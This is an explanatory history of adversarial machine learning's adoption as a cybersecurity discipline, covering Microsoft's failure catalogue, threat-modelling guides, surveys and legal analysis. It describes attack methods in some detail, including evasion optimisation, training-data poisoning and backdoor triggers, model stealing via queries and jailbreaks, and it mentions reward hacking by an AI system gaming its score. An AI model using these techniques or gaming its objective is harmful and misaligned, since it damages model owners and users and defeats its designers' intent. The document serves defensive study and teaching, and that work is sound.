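# How adversarial machine learning became a cybersecurity discipline, 2018 to 2022

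## Background: attacks on learning systems and the tools of cybersecurity

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. An attacker may want to get an advertisement past a spam filter or copy a model whose owner charges for its use. Researchers have worked on such attacks since at least 2004. Between 2018 and 2022, companies and government bodies took up the subject as a branch of cybersecurity. Technology firms set up teams to attack their own models, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published a catalogue of attacks. The US standards agency NIST drafted a vocabulary, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for work on defences. Their work combined ideas from machine learning and computer security.

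### What a trained model is

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and typically returns one probability for each possible label. The label with the highest probability is the model's answer.

To set a model's weights, developers collect examples with known right answers and choose a loss function, which measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over the examples. Afterwards, the developers measure accuracy on a validation set, which the model did not train on. A large network has millions of weights, and its developers generally can't tell by reading them what the network will do with a given input. They rely instead on the validation score, which measures performance on ordinary inputs, even though an attacker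 can choose unusual ones.

### The main attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gives the wrong output. Spammers did this early on by misspelling words typical of spam and padding their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005, spammers began to put the message inside an attached image, as Biggio and Roli recount in *Wild Patterns* (2017). Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added visual noise to defeat it.

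Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The standard real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that kept learning from its conversations. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) counts this as the first poisoning attack outside research. Poisoning can also make a model useless to everyone. In one research attack on spam filters, the "spam" contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, so the filter learned to block legitimate mail.

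A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger that only the attacker knows. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign classifier that read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the stop sign carried a particular sticker. They did this mainly by poisoning the training set with mislabeled images that contained the trigger. They assumed a customer who outsources training and accepts any model that scores well on validation data. That customer would have accepted this model, because its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network on Swedish signs, and the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average.

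Model extraction means copying a model by querying it and learning from its answers. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied a model they had put on Amazon's prediction service, using 650 queries in 70 seconds and only the interface open to any customer. An attacker can copy the simplest models with school algebra. A logistic regression with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknown numbers, and each query returns a confidence value that gives one equation, so $d+1$ queries are normally enough to solve for them. Withholding the confidence values slows the attack, by a factor of up to 100 for some models, but doesn't stop it.

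Model inversion recovers sensitive information about people from a model's outputs. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) reconstructed a recognisable image of a person's face using the person's name and access to a face-recognition model. They searched for the image that the model matched to that name with the highest confidence. Online workers shown a reconstruction from the most vulnerable of three models picked the right person out of a line-up more than 80% of the time.

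Membership inference has a narrower aim, to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was in the set reveals their diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, exploited the fact that models often behave differently on examples they trained on. They built "shadow" models that imitated the target and whose training data they knew. They then trained a classifier on the shadow models' outputs to tell members from non-members. The attack reached a median accuracy of 94% against models trained on shopping records using Google's service, and 74% against those trained using Amazon's.

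How much the attacker knows affects all of these attacks. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's internals, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. White-box tests are useful mainly for showing the worst case. A black-box attacker can still train a substitute model, develop an attack against it and try that attack on the real target, where it often succeeds. Biggio and Roli point out that the term "black-box" overstates the attacker's ignorance. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

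### Evasion as a search problem

Evasion has a compact mathematical statement. Take a model with parameters $\theta$, an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and a loss function $L$. The attacker looks for a change $d$, no larger than a bound $e$ on any single input, that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{d}\; L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y) \quad \text{subject to } |d_i| \le e \text{ for every } i$$

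The bound represents how much the attacker can change an input without being noticed. For a photograph, it might limit changes in brightness to those too slight for a person to see.

Suppose a linear spam filter multiplies three inputs by the weights 2, −1 and 3, adds the results and flags any message that scores above 1.0. A message with inputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the filter flags it. The attacker can change each input by at most 0.05. Because the message really is spam, the loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker does best by lowering the two inputs with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight.

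| Weight | Original input | Altered input | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

The score drops by 0.3 to 0.8, and the message passes. No other change within the bound does more damage.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the general rule for linear models. If a model has $n$ inputs with an average absolute weight of $m$, an attacker who can change each input by at most $e$ can shift the score by up to $e \times m \times n$. In the example, that is 0.05 × 2 × 3 = 0.3. The possible shift grows with the number of inputs, even if the limit on each change stays the same. With 3,000 inputs and the same average weight, a limit of 0.00005 allows the same shift. An image has thousands of pixels, so an attacker can spread the change across them until no single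 pixel looks different.

Random noise has far less effect than an adversarial change of the same size, because its pushes up and down mostly cancel. This is one reason ordinary testing misses the problem, and it also limits the benefit of training on random noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on randomly disturbed digits, it still misread 86% to 90% of adversarial ones, about as many as a network with no such training. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

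"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also introduced a fast way to attack models that aren't linear. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value, then changes every value by a fixed amount, $e$, in the direction that raises the loss. For a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A far smaller change, about one step of an 8-bit image, changed a large image network's classification.

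The linear account may not explain why deep networks fail. The rule is exact for linear models, but for a deep network it assumes that the function is close to linear near an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted that assumption with experiments in which the networks were markedly more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The fast attack still works on deep networks, so the dispute is over the cause.

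The same formula tells a defender what to aim for. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attacker's search as the inner half of a larger problem, in which the developer chooses the parameters that make the worst-case loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{d}\; L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y)\right]$$

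Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, and the bound on $d$ is as before. The inner problem can't be solved exactly for a deep network, so they approximated it by taking many small gradient steps and pulling the result back inside the bound after each one. Networks trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on small colour photographs. A low worst-case loss protects only against changes inside the allowed set, which doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the picture or hides part of it.

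Real attackers often use simple methods instead of optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords) had marked as uncertain. About 100 were evasion attempts, and the attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation.

### Ideas from computer security

Security engineers classify harms by the property an attack breaks. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret, integrity means a system's data and outputs stay correct, and availability means legitimate users can keep using the system. Evasion and backdoors break integrity. Poisoning can also break integrity, or it can break availability by, for example, making a spam filter block legitimate mail. Extraction, inversion and membership inference break confidentiality, although people in adversarial machine learning usually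 use "privacy" to cover both stolen models and exposed personal data.

A threat model specifies who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Without one, the claim that a model is "robust" has no definite meaning. The bound $e$ in the evasion formula is part of a threat model, and so is the assumption in *BadNets* that a dishonest contractor controls the training but never sees the customer's validation data.

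A security policy sets out what a system must protect, and an event is a security violation only if it breaks that policy. In the extraction attack on Amazon's service, Tramèr and colleagues bypassed no password or access control, and the service answered all 650 queries as its designers intended. The result counts as theft only if the policy requires the model to stay secret. A system can also do serious harm without any security violation if the people who wrote the policy never thought of that harm.

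A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the risk of an attack depends on its impact and its likelihood. In their account, developers estimate the impact through threat modelling, and an independent red team provides evidence about the likelihood by trying to break in by any means possible. Security staff at different companies also share public records, including ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of intruders' behaviour, and CVE identifiers, the serial numbers of known software flaws.

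### The secure development lifecycle

Most large software companies now build security work into each stage of development, a practice that owes much to attacks on Microsoft's software in 2001. In July of that year, Code Red began attacking Microsoft's web-server software. Code Red was a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. Siva Kumar and colleagues trace the attack to an error in a single line of code. The error permitted a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends more data than the program has set aside room for and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. Code Red infected more than 300,000 computers within two weeks, according to a news report that Microsoft later cited. A second worm, Nimda, struck the same year.

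Some customers began to reconsider using the web server. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the team behind the .NET programming platform stopped development late in 2001 to train its staff and hunt for security bugs. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent all employees a memo that put security first, and the company halted new development for two months while security experts and developers worked together to review existing products, including Windows Server 2003. That campaign became the template for a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Its director, Steve Lipner, recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that senior management authorised it in about 2004.

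*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes Microsoft's process for developing secure software. At the planning stage, a product team gets an adviser from the company's central security group. During design, the team lists the assets that the software handles and the interfaces through which someone could reach them, then estimates how likely each threat is to do harm and picks countermeasures. While writing the code, developers follow coding standards, scan the code for known kinds of error and feed it malformed inputs to see what breaks. Once the software is functionally complete, the team carries out a concentrated round of code review and testing. Before release, the central group conducts a Final Security Review, independently of the people who built the product.

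Siva Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, report that vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software. Other things also changed between versions, so these before-and-after counts don't show how much of the drop was due to the process. By 2020 the process had spread, in some form, to 122 organisations, including Google, IBM and Facebook.

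Much of this routine depends on finding and correcting a mistake in the code, such as the single bad line that Code Red exploited. In the worked example, the attacker succeeds even though the spam filter's code multiplies and adds correctly. Threat modelling and red teaming carry over to such a system fairly easily, but it is much less clear what a code scanner should look for or what a patch would be. Microsoft eventually added material on machine learning to its lifecycle.

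### Failures without an attacker

Other researchers worried about systems that go wrong without being attacked. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. One way it can fail is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its given goal in a way its designers did not want. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated this with an imaginary cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and so may switch off its own vision or cover the mess up. A related fault, the negative side effect, arises when the goal leaves something out. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. They called such events accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from a wrong objective, a careless learning process or some other error in building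 the system. They strongly supported work on security and privacy, but treated accidents as a different class of problem. The distinction makes sense because their robot has no adversary. Reward hacking still resembles evasion in the spam example, since both involve a search that finds the gap between a formal score and what people meant by it, but the system's own training runs the search instead of an outsider.

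### The field in 2018

By 2018 academic research on adversarial machine learning was growing fast. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in two years on a single preprint server. Most of the new interest dated from 2014, when researchers showed that imperceptible changes to an image could fool deep networks, and many newcomers thought the field began then. Biggio and Roli objected that work on spam filters had shown the same weakness in linear classifiers ten years earlier, and that the newcomers were rediscovering known results.

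The older work had already borrowed from security: it used threat models and sorted attacks by whether they violated integrity, availability or privacy. Biggio and Roli urged designers to simulate attacks before deployment, much as Microsoft's lifecycle required for ordinary software. Academics had held workshops on machine learning and computer security since 2007. But few heads of security teams seem to have followed this work. As late as 2020, only five of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed said they had a working knowledge of the subject.

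## Microsoft's catalogue of failures and what organisations said they lacked

In November 2019 Microsoft published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a list of seventeen ways a machine-learning system can fail, written for people who had not followed the research. It has one table for failures that an attacker causes and another for failures that arise without an attacker. Two of the five authors worked at Microsoft and three at Harvard. They counted more than 200 papers on adversarial attacks from the previous two years, too many for most engineers, lawyers and policymakers to keep up with. When they tried out a draft on teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners, developers and lawyers kept matching the new failures to attacks they already knew, such as data theft. Much of the catalogue is an attempt to explain how the new failures differ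 from those attacks.

### The two tables

The catalogue counts a failure as intentional if an adversary is trying to cause a misclassification, expose the system's training data or steal its algorithm. Six of the eleven intentional failures are the standard research attacks: evasion (which the catalogue calls perturbation), poisoning, model inversion, membership inference, model stealing and backdoors. A seventh is evasion with physical objects, such as patterned glasses that defeat face recognition.

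The other four are less familiar. An attacker can "reprogram" a model, using special queries to make it do a task its owner never intended. Researchers had made an image classifier count squares this way, and suggested that a spammer could get a photo service's model to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A dishonest provider of machine-learning services can recover a customer's private training data. Someone can tamper with a public model that other developers download and build on. An attacker can also exploit an ordinary bug in the underlying software instead of attacking the model.

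The catalogue defines an unintentional failure as "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Its table lists six, starting with reward hacking and side effects. The example for side effects, the robot and the vase, is copied from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Distributional shift means that a system is used in conditions it wasn't trained in. In the catalogue's example, two software agents learned to reach a goal without touching lava, then failed to avoid the lava after researchers moved it slightly. Natural adversarial examples are unaltered inputs that a model gets wrong, found by searching for its mistakes. Common corruptions include fog, noise and changes in brightness. The last entry is incomplete testing, as when developers prepare for an attacker who alters a stop sign but overlook that the wind might knock it down.

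The definition fits reward hacking well, because a system that games its score has done what its formal goal rewards, but it fits common corruptions badly. A classifier that misreads a foggy photograph has not produced a formally correct result. The six entries all lack an attacker, so the second table in effect collects everything that the first leaves out.

The tables also differ in what they record. The table of attacks has one column for which of confidentiality, integrity and availability each attack compromises, and another for whether the attacker is misusing the system in a technical sense. Labels beside many of the examples mark the attack as white-box or black-box. In the table of unintentional failures, the "Compromises" column has the same entry in all six rows, "Safety of the system", and there is no column for knowledge or access.

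Some of these gaps were unavoidable, because there is no attacker's knowledge to record when a failure has no attacker. But other facts about reward hacking or side effects would have helped engineers, such as whether ordinary testing would reveal the problem and who would have to fix it. Because all six failures have the same label, engineers can't use the table to distinguish kinds of harm or decide which failure to deal with first.

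### Why most attacks broke no access rule

The summary lists seven of the eleven attacks as not violating the traditional technical notion of access: evasion, evasion with physical objects, poisoning, inversion, membership inference, stealing and reprogramming. In nearly all the examples, the attacker sends the model an input, as any customer may, and reads the answer. Checking who sent a picture doesn't show whether its pixels will fool the classifier. A person needed only a Twitter account to poison Tay. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues write that "it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system".

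The "No" describes the usual route of an attack, but some attackers take another. In one of Microsoft's own examples of poisoning, published the same month, an attacker breaks into a data supplier's website and alters figures that a company then uses to train its model. This has the same effect on the model as sending in bad data through an open channel, but it also breaks an access rule.

The four "Yes" entries are the dishonest provider, the tampered public model, the backdoor and the software bug. The detailed table is less definite about these than the summary. Whether a provider that extracts a customer's data has exceeded its access may depend on their contract. According to the catalogue, planting malicious code in a public collection of models "feels like a technological violation", but existing law may not fit it well.

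The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends heavily on access. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) analysed eight of the catalogue's attacks under two of the Act's provisions. One prohibits obtaining information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The other prohibits intentionally causing damage by knowingly sending code or commands. The Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system.

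They assumed the attacker was a legitimate user of a paid image-recognition service, with terms of use modelled on Google's. Courts disagreed about what counts as exceeding authorised access. Appeal courts covering New York and California read the phrase narrowly, so that a user broke the law only by getting past a technical barrier. Those covering Texas, Illinois and Massachusetts read it broadly, so that a user could also break the law by using permitted access for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaching a policy or terms of service.

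| Attack | Access offence (narrow reading) | Access offence (broad reading) | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a public model | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting a software bug | Yes | Yes | Yes |

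For these eight attacks, the answers under the narrow reading match the catalogue's answers on access, because both depend on whether the attacker gets past a technical barrier. Model stealing is doubtful under the broad reading because terms of service often forbid reverse engineering, and a court might decide that copying a model through its outputs counts as that. Evasion falls under none of the three columns because, although the system gives a wrong answer, the attacker has deleted nothing, corrupted no files and broken none of the assumed terms.

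The law on evasion was less settled than the table suggests. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) had suggested that prosecutors might treat evasion as a violation of the damage provision. If someone altered the image of a cheque so that a bank's software read a higher value, the image could count as code and the bank's loss as damage. By the same reasoning, a sticker on a stop sign could be code that damages a self-driving car. Two people worked on both papers, so the difference looks like a change of mind, or at least a sign of how much the legal answer depends on the example.

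The Supreme Court settled most of the disagreement about access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in June 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a police database to sell the information. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases, according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*. Someone who may see the information but uses it for a forbidden purpose does not break this law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reports that the Court compared the limits on access to a gate that is up or down, and did not decide whether those limits have to be technical.

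The ruling weakens the case for treating inversion, membership inference or model stealing by an ordinary customer as an access offence. It did not address the damage provision, so poisoning and reprogramming remain legally risky. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues had predicted and welcomed a narrow ruling. They thought terms of service mostly deterred the honest researchers who read them. They expected a narrow ruling to make companies build technical protections instead of relying on those terms, and to make researchers less afraid to test real systems.

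Companies had reason to doubt that other laws would help them. After Tramèr and colleagues showed how to copy models by attacking several firms' services, including BigML's, BigML replied that such copying violates intellectual property law. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues pointed out that nobody had established this. Copyright protects the way a program is written but not its function, and a stolen model usually reproduces only the function. Trade-secret law requires the owner to have taken reasonable precautions. A contract binds only the customer who signed it, so it may not help if that customer publishes the copied model.

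They also considered who is liable when a drone misreads its surroundings and injures someone. A court would normally compare the manufacturer's conduct with standard industry practice. They wrote that no such standard existed for adversarial examples or reward hacking, so both halves of the catalogue raised the same liability problem.

A workshop of security, machine-learning and legal specialists returned to the hacking law in July 2022. In the workshop's report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) agreed that many attacks may involve no unauthorised access. But they advised against a new law, because malicious attacks were probably illegal under other statutes and a ban on "AI hacking" could easily cover too much. For example, wearing sunglasses makes a face-recognition system less accurate, and they did not think such behaviour was easy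 to distinguish from an attack.

### The threat-modelling guide and the bug bar

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues wanted the catalogue to change how engineers worked, and they reported that Microsoft had already revised its development process company-wide. Engineers building machine-learning systems now had a guide to the threats to consider before release, and staff who handled security incidents had a "bug bar", a reference for judging how serious a reported flaw is.

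*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is organised around the eleven attacks. Security engineers and data scientists rarely have the same skills, so the guide provides questions for them to work through together in a design review. They are to assume that an attacker has already compromised the training data and ask how they would know. Other questions are whether the model returns raw confidence scores, which help someone copy it, and whether the team could restore an earlier version after an attack. Marshall and colleagues considered poisoning the greatest threat of the time, because developers relied on unvetted public data and had no standard way to detect tampering.

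For each attack the guide names a parallel from conventional security and gives a severity rating.

| Attack | Conventional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion that produces an answer the attacker chose | Gaining extra privileges remotely | Critical |
| Evasion that produces any wrong answer or lowers confidence | Temporary denial of service | Important |
| Evasion with physical objects | Gaining extra privileges, running code remotely | Critical |
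| Poisoning aimed at particular cases | A compromised machine inside the network | Critical |
| Poisoning that ruins the whole data set | Denial of service by a logged-in user | Important |
| Model inversion | Covert disclosure of information | Important; Critical for personal data |
| Membership inference | Data privacy | No rating |
| Model stealing | Disclosure of valuable information | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise Moderate |
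| Reprogramming | Abuse of an account | Important to Critical |
| Provider recovering training data | Targeted disclosure of information | Important for personal data, otherwise Moderate |
| Tampering with a public model | Compromised outside component | Critical |
| Backdoor | Compromised software update | Critical |
| Exploiting a software bug | Compromised open-source component | Up to Critical |

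Marshall and colleagues did not rate membership inference because they classed it as a privacy issue, which a different group at Microsoft would handle.

None of the six unintentional failures appears in the guide or received a severity rating. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) state in the bug bar that it "focuses entirely on intentional/malicious behaviors" that would lead to a security incident or a fix. Reward hacking can be fixed, since a developer can correct a badly chosen reward and release a new version, but it was excluded because it involves no malice. One of the guide's review questions, how the team would know if the outputs were wrong but nothing reported an error, could apply to both intentional and unintentional failures. The guide links it only to the sections on evasion and poisoning.

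The bug bar has changed since the catalogue first described it. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that it rated each vulnerability, but it now lists nine threats without ratings, and readers have to look for the ratings in the guide. It merges the two entries about dishonest providers and omits ordinary software bugs. Soon after the release, Adam Shostack, who has written a book on threat modelling, raised a related problem in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). He asked for names and version numbers on threat models for machine learning so that people could discuss them precisely.

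In August 2023, Microsoft issued a fuller severity classification for AI that narrowed what counts as a security flaw. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) requires the reporter to show a clear change to a valid input that consistently produces wrong outputs and affects security. Finding inputs that a model gets wrong is not enough, so the catalogue's natural adversarial examples are ordinary bugs under this rule. Microsoft also excluded manipulated answers that only the attacker would see, and asked people to report them through the product's own feedback channel.

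The classification in use in mid-2026 is broader, though it still has no entry for reward hacking or side effects. Microsoft now rates membership inference as Moderate or Low depending on how confidential the data is, which closes one gap from 2019. A new list covers harmful content, including hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and unequal treatment of different groups. The company accepts that such content may come from a malfunction as well as from malicious use, so its security staff can investigate a model that treats people unfairly even when no attacker is involved. However, it classes these reports only as in or out of scope, "without severity ratings", instead of rating them from Low to Critical.

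The 2019 documents remain in use. Microsoft lists the catalogue as a "Threat taxonomy" on its index of security documentation, although more than a third of the entries involve no attacker. Its current advice on AI threats still refers readers to the 2019 guide. Microsoft (2026) announced in February that it was expanding its Security Development Lifecycle to cover concerns specific to AI. The company has also begun to describe threat modelling more broadly. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* presents it as a way to prepare for "real-world failures or adversarial exploits" and mentions emergent behaviour alongside misuse.

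### The interviews with 28 organisations

Three months after the catalogue came out, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, another group at Microsoft, reported on how well prepared other organisations were. They had interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the organisation's systems, who were sometimes the same person. Sixteen of the organisations built models with standard toolkits, ten relied on machine-learning services from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and two built models from scratch.

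One would expect more awareness than usual in this sample. The interviewers chose organisations with fairly mature investments in machine learning, and all of them knew the Security Development Lifecycle. Ten were cybersecurity firms, the largest group, and none were start-ups. Most operated in the United States or Europe.

All 28 organisations said that the security of AI mattered to their business, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. The six that were ready to assign staff to the problem were all large organisations or government bodies. One security analyst was more worried about fraudulent emails and malicious software, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts wrongly assumed that toolkits from companies like Google and Facebook had already been hardened against such attacks. Some organisations that bought machine learning as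 a service expected the provider to defend against these attacks.

The interviewers asked each organisation which of the catalogue's eleven attacks would hurt it most. The study left out reward hacking and the other unintentional failures. Ten organisations chose poisoning, six model stealing, four inversion, four backdoors, three membership inference and two evasion. Nobody chose any of the other five, though some organisations may still have cared about them, since each could name only one attack. Few if any of the organisations made cars, drones or other machines that a doctored road sign could fool, so they had less reason to choose attacks of that kind.

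Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues suspected that poisoning ranked first because people remembered the chatbot Tay. One financial company mentioned Tay when describing its fear that its system would start giving customers inappropriate recommendations. The figure for evasion was low even though academic research concentrated on it. Musser and colleagues later complained about the same mismatch, noting that much of this research assumes an attacker who can change individual pixels.

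The paper's numbers don't all agree. The introduction reports that 25 of 28 organisations lack the right tools to secure their systems. The findings put the figure at 22 of 25, because three government organisations gave no satisfactory answer. Counting those three as lacking tools would produce the first figure, and the share is just under 90% either way. The votes for the top attack add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. The breakdown by type of organisation also adds up to 29, because it lists 23 in security-sensitive fields where the text has 22. An extra organisation counted in some places and not others could explain both totals, but so could two separate errors. These discrepancies don't change the main result, but the sample is so small and hand-picked that a difference of four votes to three means little.

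### The agenda that came out of the interviews

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues then went through the Security Development Lifecycle stage by stage and listed twelve things that ordinary software had and machine learning lacked. Later institutions worked on three of them.

The first was a shared repository of attacks. The study proposed that researchers who discover a new attack on machine learning register it in ATT&CK. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released that October with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch.

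The study also called for red teams to attack machine-learning systems before release. Red teaming was already a requirement for selling some software to the US government, but Facebook was the only company the authors knew of with a red team for AI.

The last of the three was a way to track and score vulnerabilities. A flaw in ordinary software gets a CVE identifier and a severity score out of ten. The authors asked researchers to register flaws in models in the same way, but admitted it was unclear how to score them. People were still working on this on 30 June 2026, when Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the company modelled the scale on the existing software score and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

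Several of the remaining gaps were harder to fill by copying what software engineers do. A code scanner maps a program's possible paths and searches them for known kinds of mistake. Some tools could attack a finished model with adversarial examples, but almost nothing could examine a model for weaknesses without running it. Investigators know which logs and files to collect after a break-in, but it wasn't clear whether they needed the model file, the queries, the training data or all of these after an attack on a model.

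Repairing a model was no easier. Microsoft could take Tay offline, but a company can't as easily withdraw a model that runs on its customers' devices. No one knew how to show that a "patched" model had lost the weakness and still worked as well as before. In 2022, Musser and colleagues also found repair difficult, because a patch may require expensive retraining, which can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. They expected organisations to leave many flawed models in service and try to limit the harm.

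### What later surveys found

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), the largest of the later surveys, used an anonymous questionnaire to ask 139 practitioners about their knowledge, their worries and any incidents they had seen. Of these, 28.7% said they knew about adversarial machine learning. The 2020 figure was five organisations out of 28, or about 18%.

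The difference between the two figures isn't good evidence of progress, because one counts individuals describing themselves and the other counts organisations. Grosse and colleagues' figure is also probably too high. They found some of their respondents in online groups for practitioners, including one for users of a toolkit for testing and defending models, whose members would know more than most. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined to fill it in because they knew too little, hadn't come across the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work.

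Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five (3.6%) described an incident that belongs to adversarial machine learning. The other descriptions were too vague to classify, or concerned data breaches and ordinary intrusions such as the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

Even the five are not all clear cases. Two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One involved job applicants who flooded a recruitment system to improve their chances. Another was a vague remark about retraining systems to give false outputs. The most detailed came from a company whose partner employed people to label training data. The labellers stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared losing their jobs to automation.

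Respondents' concern is harder to interpret than the incidents they reported. About half thought an attack in the next twelve months was unlikely, and 17.2% thought one was likely. Grosse and colleagues also asked about an attack they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents took it less seriously than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

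Many respondents did not separate attacks from other failures as the catalogue does. Six rated evasion as relevant but not as a security matter, and one of them suggested that it might just be overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. Another respondent described something like poisoning without an attacker. A badly configured filter had made one family of malicious software so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. This did much the same damage for the people running the system as an attack would have, but in the catalogue's terms it was an unintentional failure, which the bug bar did not cover.

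*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is more recent but adds little about trends. The researchers surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited through a conference in 2023, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. Five of the 12 had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. That is a much higher share than in the 2022 survey, but a vulnerability need not involve an attack. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five named poisoning as the attack they would expect, which was also the top answer in 2020. Respondents with a security background were more concerned about attacks, while a machine-learning background made no clear difference. Kakkad and colleagues treat these results as exploratory.

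Nobody has asked a comparable group the 2020 questions again, so the surveys can't show how far awareness has risen. The low incident counts also don't prove that attacks are rare. Musser and colleagues give two reasons why an organisation might never report one. Detecting an attack on a model can take machine learning expertise that security teams often lack, and a company that did notice an attack had no trusted forum for telling others. Most of what the workshop's participants knew about weaknesses in AI systems came from academic research, cybersecurity companies and teams that attacked their own employers' systems.

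## AI red teams in companies and government

According to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, the US Defense Department ran exercises during the Cold War in which a "red team" played the Soviet Union, and computer security staff adopted the name a few decades later. Red teaming of AI systems was still rare in early 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* noted that there were many theoretical papers on attacks but that systematic testing of real systems "has only just begun". Over the next five years Microsoft, Facebook, the Pentagon and Google all set up AI red teams.

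### How an exercise runs

An exercise starts with a threat model. Google's team chooses an attacker, then works out what that person would target and which steps they would take, as *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) explains. The team also reads recent research to separate practical attacks from theoretical ones. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, lead author of the failure catalogue, founded Microsoft's team. That team gets information about current threats from the company's intelligence staff, then agrees with Microsoft's other red teams on which weaknesses to target, according to *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI* (Shrivastava, 2023).

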